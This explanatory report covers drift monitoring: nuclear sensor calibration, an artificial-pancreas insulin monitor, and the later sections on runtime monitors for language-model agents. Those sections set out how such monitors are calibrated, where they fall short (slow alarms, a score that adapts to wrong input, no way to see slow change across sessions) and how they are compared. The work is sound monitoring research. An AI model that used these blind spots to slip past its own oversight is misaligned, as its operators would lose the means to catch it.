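US rules require a plant to set its automatic protection to correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. They also require tests, calibrations or inspections to keep the equipment working properly. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the rules incorporate, calls for a way to check each safety sensor during operation "with a high degree of confidence", for example by disturbing the measured quantity, feeding the sensor a substitute input, or comparing related channels.

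According to the draft evaluation, these provisions do not prescribe a window length or a false-alarm rate. The time scales come from each plant's technical specifications, which set the calibration schedule, and from the method the plant adopts. AMS's method specifies monthly analysis, while the backstop varies between groups of transmitters.

Plants in the United States were slow to use online monitoring after its approval. In a 1995 report, NRC staff concluded that plants could monitor sensor drift without disturbing the instruments. The NRC approved the method in 2000 with fourteen conditions. Shumaker reports in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive. In 2006, one plant applied to use the method but withdrew its application after questions from the NRC.

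The NRC accepted AMS's method in August 2021, subject to the terms of the NRC's safety evaluation. In 2022, the operator of Vogtle 1 and 2 proposed to calibrate transmitters based on their condition instead of on a fixed schedule (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2022). The NRC approved the change, which AMS describes as the first use of its approved method. NextEra, another operator, has applied to use the method at seven reactors. On an undated page, AMS reports six approved reactors and applications for eleven more.

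The approved method covers only certain pressure, level and flow transmitters, and it estimates the true value only by simple averaging and parity space. A plant that wanted to use a neural network or another model for the estimate would need separate approval, even if the machine being monitored were conventional.

### A monitor for insulin commands

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little can damage tissue over time. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the pump. Zhou and colleagues tested it in simulation with two controllers, neither of which they present as learned. The learning is in the monitor, which fits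 its limits to each patient.

The monitor uses the glucose reading, the insulin command, and an estimate of how much earlier insulin is still active in the body. It also considers whether glucose and active insulin are rising or falling. A command that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another, so twelve rules describe which commands to avoid in which situations. One rule, for example, forbids a cut in insulin if all of the following are true:

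- Glucose is above its target and rising.
- Active insulin is falling.
- Active insulin is below a limit β.

Medical knowledge supplies the form of each rule, and data supply the limits. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into simulated controllers and used the runs that became hazardous to choose β. They wanted the rule to cover those runs without covering many safe ones. For the rule above, let r be β minus the active insulin in a hazardous run. The rule covers the run if r is positive. The fitting procedure minimizes the average of

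loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

This loss penalizes a missed hazard more than an overly broad rule. It is 5.37 at r = −2, where the rule misses the run by a wide margin, and 1.15 at r = 2, where the rule covers the run by a wide margin. The loss is lowest at about r = 0.5, where the rule covers the run by a small margin.

When a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it. In the tests, it stopped the insulin if it predicted the patient would get too much, and gave a fixed maximum dose if it predicted too little. It kept correcting commands until the patient returned to a safe state. The monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers could also use it with a learned controller, but the tests did not include one.

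### Warning times and errors

Zhou and colleagues tested each controller on ten virtual patients. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, with a new reading every five minutes. They injected 882 faults per patient, such as a frozen value or a maximum reading, which gave 8,820 runs with each controller. Without a monitor, about 34% of the runs with the first controller and 39% with the second became hazardous.

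With the first controller, the hazard came on average about three hours after the fault. The monitor warned of the hazard about two hours ahead on average, so it typically took about an hour to react to the fault. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard came before the fault was injected, so the controller had failed without it.

The monitor's false-alarm rate was about 1% or less per five-minute sample, but the monitor raised a false alarm in 12% of the runs without a hazard for one controller and 10% for the other. At 12%, a patient would have a false alarm about once every four days. The rate in normal use could be lower, because those runs contained injected faults. The monitor missed at most about 2% of hazards, whether counted per sample or per run.

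A simpler monitor based on general medical guidelines did much worse. It missed about a third of the hazards with the first controller. With the second, it missed none but raised false alarms on 99% of the samples without a hazard.

Three monitors built with standard machine learning gave warnings about 40 minutes earlier on average, but they raised more false alarms. One of them, a decision tree, gave a false alarm in 56% of hazard-free runs with the first controller and in nearly all such runs with the second. Each false alarm can change the dose. Zhou and colleagues reran the simulations with four monitors that all corrected commands in the same way.

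| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fitted to each patient | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree gave the longest warning of the four, yet prevented fewer hazards than the fitted rules. The glucose model usually warned too late. Even the best monitor failed to prevent almost half of the hazards, partly because a pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. If too much is already active in the body, stopping the pump may not be enough. In that case, the patient has already left the recoverable set described in the last section, although glucose may still be normal.

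### Sensor drift and changing patients

These tests used faults that occurred once per run and then ended, so they do not show how the monitor would respond to a slow drift over days or weeks. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the glucose readings were correct or that another system protected them. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that an artificial pancreas be able to handle wrong sensor readings as well as wrong doses, and suggests simulating both during development.

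Without that protection, a drifting sensor would mislead both the controller and the monitor. Suppose the target is 120 mg/dl and the patient's true glucose is 90, but the sensor reads 40 too high. Both would receive a reading of 130, so the controller might give more insulin and the monitor might allow it. One of the monitor's rules could even prevent the controller from stopping the insulin if the monitor estimated that little was active. A separate blood test could reveal the error, much as a calibrated transmitter reveals drift shared by a whole group.

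A patient's response to insulin can also change. For three patients, the monitor missed 0 to 2% of hazards with limits fitted to the individual and 21 to 28% with limits fitted to other patients. This suggests that a patient's own limits could become unsuitable if their response changed. Zhou and colleagues propose fitting the limits to several days of the patient's data before use. Refitting them regularly would keep them current but, as with a rolling baseline, would risk absorbing sensor drift.

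## Monitoring language-model agents and other AI services

A language-model agent is also a learned controller. The language model reads a task, picks a software tool such as a web search or an email program, reads the tool's output and picks the next tool. Its errors can feed back as they do in a machine, because a misleading search result stays in the text the model reads before later steps.

### What carries over from machines

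Detecting slow drift in an agent still requires a long window, a frozen baseline and a false-alarm budget, and an alarm still has to come before the damage. Finding a signal is difficult because no physical model predicts which tool an agent should use next, so operators can't compute a residual. They can instead monitor the mix of tools the agent uses, a score from a second model, or the error rate in a sample of outputs that people have checked. Correct answers are scarce because, while a technician can check a thermometer in minutes, an expert may need an hour to check one research summary.

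Tasks also change. An agent in an accounts department may send far more emails at the end of each month without working any worse. These changes resemble a machine's switches between operating modes, except that users keep inventing new tasks.

The supplier may also replace the underlying model, which can change the agent's behavior abruptly. A baseline of tool use then becomes outdated, because the new model may do the same work with different tools. A limit on the error rate still applies, since users need the same quality as before. If the old version is still available, the operator can run both on the same test tasks to see what changed.

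### Rules that check one action at a time

A common safeguard checks each action against fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden tools. Fernandez (2026) argues in *From Admission to Invariants* that such rules cannot show whether an agent still behaves as it did when the operator approved it. The study covers agents that can hand part of a task to another agent. Delegation depth is the number of these handovers in a chain.

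Fernandez measures the change since approval with a weighted sum:

deviation = 0.40·T + 0.35·R + 0.25·D

- T compares the agent's mix of tools, P, with the mix in a frozen 50-step baseline, Q. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½·Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½·Σ Q·log₂(Q/M), where M is the average of the two mixes. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tool in common.
- R is the average risk score of the tools used. The scores run from 0.10 for reading data to 0.90 for a risky delegation.
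- D is the distance of the average delegation depth from its baseline value, divided by two baseline standard deviations and capped at 1.

An EWMA with a smoothing constant of 0.15 then smooths the sum. At the end of one run, T was 0.243, R was 0.347 and D was near zero, so the sum was 0.40·0.243 + 0.35·0.347 = 0.22.

Fernandez simulated three kinds of drift, each starting at step 50, with an alarm limit of 0.20. The tools were "safe", "boundary" or "risky".

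| Drift | What changes | Alarm in the 300-step run | Alarm in the 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Safe tools fall from 75% to 15% of actions, and boundary tools rise from 20% to 75% | Step 256 | Step 794 |
| Delegation | Depth rises from 1 to 5 | Step 130 | Step 336 |
| Context | Safe tools fall to 20%, boundary tools rise to 60% and risky tools rise from 5% to 20% | Step 258 | Step 802 |

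Subtracting the 50 steps before onset gives delays of 206, 80 and 208 steps in the short runs and 744, 286 and 752 in the long ones. Delegation drift raises the alarm first because D reaches its cap of 1, which alone adds 0.25 to the score. The fixed rules triggered no enforcement action in any of the 3,000 steps of the long runs.

That last result follows from how Fernandez built the scenarios. The rules banned two tools that the simulated agents did not have and limited the depth to 10 when it never rose above 5, so no run could have broken a rule. The accompanying theorem is sound for rules that depend only on single actions, but it nearly restates that assumption. Fernandez says that every practical enforcement system he knows of meets the assumption, yet an ordinary rate limit, such as 20 emails an hour, depends on past actions.

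The growth in deviation is more informative, but the score was already about 0.15 before the tool drift began. More than half of that came from R, which measures the risk of the tools rather than the change in risk since the baseline. Fernandez does not report a long run without drift, so the false-alarm rate at a limit of 0.20 is unknown.

The score is also slow to detect drift. In the short tool-drift run, the alarm came 206 steps after the onset, when safe tools had fallen from 75% to about 26% of actions. The reported numbers match an average over the whole run, since R ended at 0.347 while the last 50 actions alone average 0.448. With an accurately known baseline, the share of safe tools in the latest 50 actions would have reached the running example's limit of 4.89 standard deviations about 150 steps after the onset.

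Fernandez also tested a detector with a rolling baseline. Under tool drift, its score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the baseline adapted to the change. Fernandez doesn't say when this detector would have raised an alarm, so it is unclear which detector would have warned first.

Two further tests used real agent software. In six runs on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the alarm came an average of 126 steps after the drift began, but a simple program chose the tools in place of a language model. In n8n, a workflow tool, the score passed a higher limit of 0.30 within nine steps. The final component values reported for that run add up to 0.32, but the reported score is 0.40.

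OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole action sequences before restoring limited internal access to a long-running model.

### Residuals from the agent's own expectations

A monitor can use an agent's expectations in place of a physical model's predictions. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested this on an agent that searches for passages to answer questions. Software represents the agent's current state and each passage as vectors. The state vector serves as a prediction of the next passage, and the residual ν is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

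The monitor squares each residual and divides the result by S, a measure of the residual's normal size, to get an energy. It then averages the latest three energies to get a score. If S is 0.09, residuals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 give energies of 1, 2.8 and 4, and a score of 2.6. The alarm limit is the 95th percentile of the scores in normal runs.

In Or's experiment, an agent ran 120 episodes of 30 steps each. From step 5 onwards, the search tool used a query from a different question, so it returned real passages on the wrong subject. The monitor detected this in 79.2% of episodes, after 7.81 steps on average. The agent's score returned to its normal range after only 3% of the detections. When Or removed the option to switch search methods, no episode recovered, much as a fallback controller cannot help if it reads the same faulty sensor.

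An agent without the recovery measures adapted to the wrong passages. Its residual shrank again while its state moved further from the original question, and the score crossed the limit in only 7% of episodes. The same effect was described earlier for classifiers that adapt before the evidence builds up. But the published algorithm changes the agent only after a detection, so the algorithm doesn't explain why the detection rates differ so much.

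Or gives no false-alarm rate for normal episodes. If 5% of normal scores exceed the limit, ten independent windows would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of episodes. The 7% figure suggests that the true rate was much lower, at least for the agent without recovery.

### One limit on a safety score

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to estimate, at each step, the probability that the output so far is safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed limit, without using a window.

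The limit comes from past outputs with known outcomes, much as the recovery deadline came from past recoveries. With 199 safe outputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, it is the highest value that the scores of no more than 9 of those outputs ever fall below. A safe output counts as a false alarm if its score falls below the limit at any step, so the calibration already allows for repeated checks within one output. A stricter version lowers the limit to allow for an unlucky calibration sample.

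Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two monitors based on e-processes, using the same scores. On mathematics problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong solutions, but the single limit raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. The delay is measured only on the wrong solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases, but late, can look slower than it is.

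The quality of the score affected detection more than the statistical method did. The single limit caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset when the scoring model was trained to spot harmful text as it appears, but no monitor caught more than 80% when a general safety classifier scored recorded attempts to provoke a model. Using the writing model's own confidence in its words instead of a second model requires almost no extra computing, but it caught only about 50% of wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the second model, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

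### Slow change across sessions

As published, neither Or's monitor nor the single limit can detect slow change across sessions. Or's window covers three steps of one episode. Schirmer and colleagues judge each output or conversation separately, and their guarantee assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, an assumption that drift violates.

An operator can add the missing time scale by recording how often the single limit flags a conversation. Suppose it normally flags 5% of 1,000 conversations a day. If conversations are independent, the daily share has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. A rise to 6% is 1.45 standard deviations on one day, but if it lasts 16 days, the average over those days is 5.8 of its own standard deviations above normal, which exceeds the limit of 5.40 for the fifteen doubling windows. The alarm would not show whether the agent, its tasks or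 the scoring model had changed.

Fernandez's measure can detect change across sessions if the operator continues the record from one session to the next, because its baseline stays frozen. But the measure averages over the whole record, which would become a serious weakness as the record grew. If an agent suddenly switched to a new mix of tools after 10,000 normal actions, it would have to take another 10,000 before the new mix made up half of the average. Comparing windows of several lengths with the same frozen baseline would avoid this delay.

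### A few human labels and many automatic scores

A change in tool use or in an automatic score may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the error rate itself and ignore changes that don't raise it much. Their method needs correct answers for some of the outputs, though the answers may arrive late.

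Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the method so that a few human labels can correct many automatic ones. For each batch, the estimated error rate is

estimate = H + λ·(A₁ − A₀)

Here H is the error rate people find in the conversations they review, A₀ is the rate an automatic judge gives for those conversations, and A₁ is the rate it gives for the rest. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

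If people review a random 20 of a week's 100 conversations and find errors in 6, H is 30%. If the judge flags 7 of the same 20, A₀ is 35%, and if it flags 32 of the other 80, A₁ is 40%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 30 + (40 − 35) = 35%. A judge that flags too many conversations does so in both groups, so its bias cancels on average. The correction is recalculated for every batch, so it also works if a supplier replaces the judge.

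The best λ depends on how well the judge agrees with people. If the judge's and people's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 and equal variances, the best λ is 0.7·80/100 = 0.56, and the estimate becomes 32.8%. Its standard error falls from 10.2 to 8.0 percentage points, as if people had reviewed 33 conversations instead of 20. The monitor has to set λ from earlier batches, because setting it from the current one could bias the estimate.

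The monitor then averages the estimates from all batches so far, subtracts a margin for chance, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the limit. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library that includes this method, derives the margin from the same betting argument as an e-process, so checking after every batch is safe. If nine earlier weeks averaged 29%, the new estimate of 32.8% raises the average only to 29.4%, so the monitor would not yet raise an alarm with a limit of 30%.

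In Zhang and colleagues' test on a question-answering model, harder questions arrived from step 200, and the true average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with one human label and 15 unlabelled answers per step, compared with step 530 with human labels alone. The average alarm time ranged from step 509 with the weakest judge to step 450 with the strongest. The allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm was 25%, which is high for a service that runs for years.

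A slow drift takes longer to detect. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that invents facts in 28% of conversations, where the limit is 30%. People review 20 of 100 conversations each week. After week 15, the true rate climbs to 63% over 30 weeks. The rate passes 30% in week 18, but the alarm comes in week 38, when the rate is about 55%. That run allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. Testing each week separately did not solve the problem, because it raised four false alarms in 50 weeks without drift.

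Averaging over the whole history causes much of this delay. Suppose the error rate jumps from 28% to 38% after a year. Even with perfect knowledge of every conversation, the average since launch would take 13 weeks to reach 30%, while an average of the latest 12 weeks would pass it in the third week. GLIDE recommends averaging only recent batches for this reason. The margin would then have to be set for the shorter window.

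### Paired windows for service alerts

Software operators already monitor services over several time windows at once. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its reliability-engineering guidance, starts from a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by 0.1%, so a steady burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in 30 days.

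| Long window | Short window | Burn rate that raises an alert | Budget used in a full long window at that rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket |

An alert fires only when both windows listed in a table row exceed that row's burn rate. The long window shows that the problem is significant, and the short window, a twelfth as long, shows that it is still happening. The one-hour alert therefore stops within about five minutes after an outage ends, instead of continuing for up to an hour.

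For a service that had no errors before, a total outage triggers the alert with the one-hour window after about 52 seconds. A lasting error rate of 0.5% (a burn rate of 5) stays below the limits for calling an engineer but opens a ticket after 14.4 hours. As in the earlier scheme for machines, the window that raises the alarm determines the response.

These limits are based on the error budget rather than the size of the noise, so they work poorly when there are few requests. With 10 requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and immediately alerts an engineer. The paired windows therefore work better for signals recorded for every agent action, such as failed tool calls, than for 20 human reviews a week.

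The burn-rate thresholds also have to suit the objective. If the objective is for an agent to complete 90% of its tasks, even failing every task gives a burn rate of only 10, so the one-hour alert, set at 14.4, could never go off.

For services with little traffic, Google suggests adding artificial requests. For an agent, these could be a fixed set of test tasks that it repeats every day. Because the tasks stay the same, a falling success rate would point to the agent or its tools rather than a change in what users ask for. But artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users, so the operator should count real and artificial requests separately.
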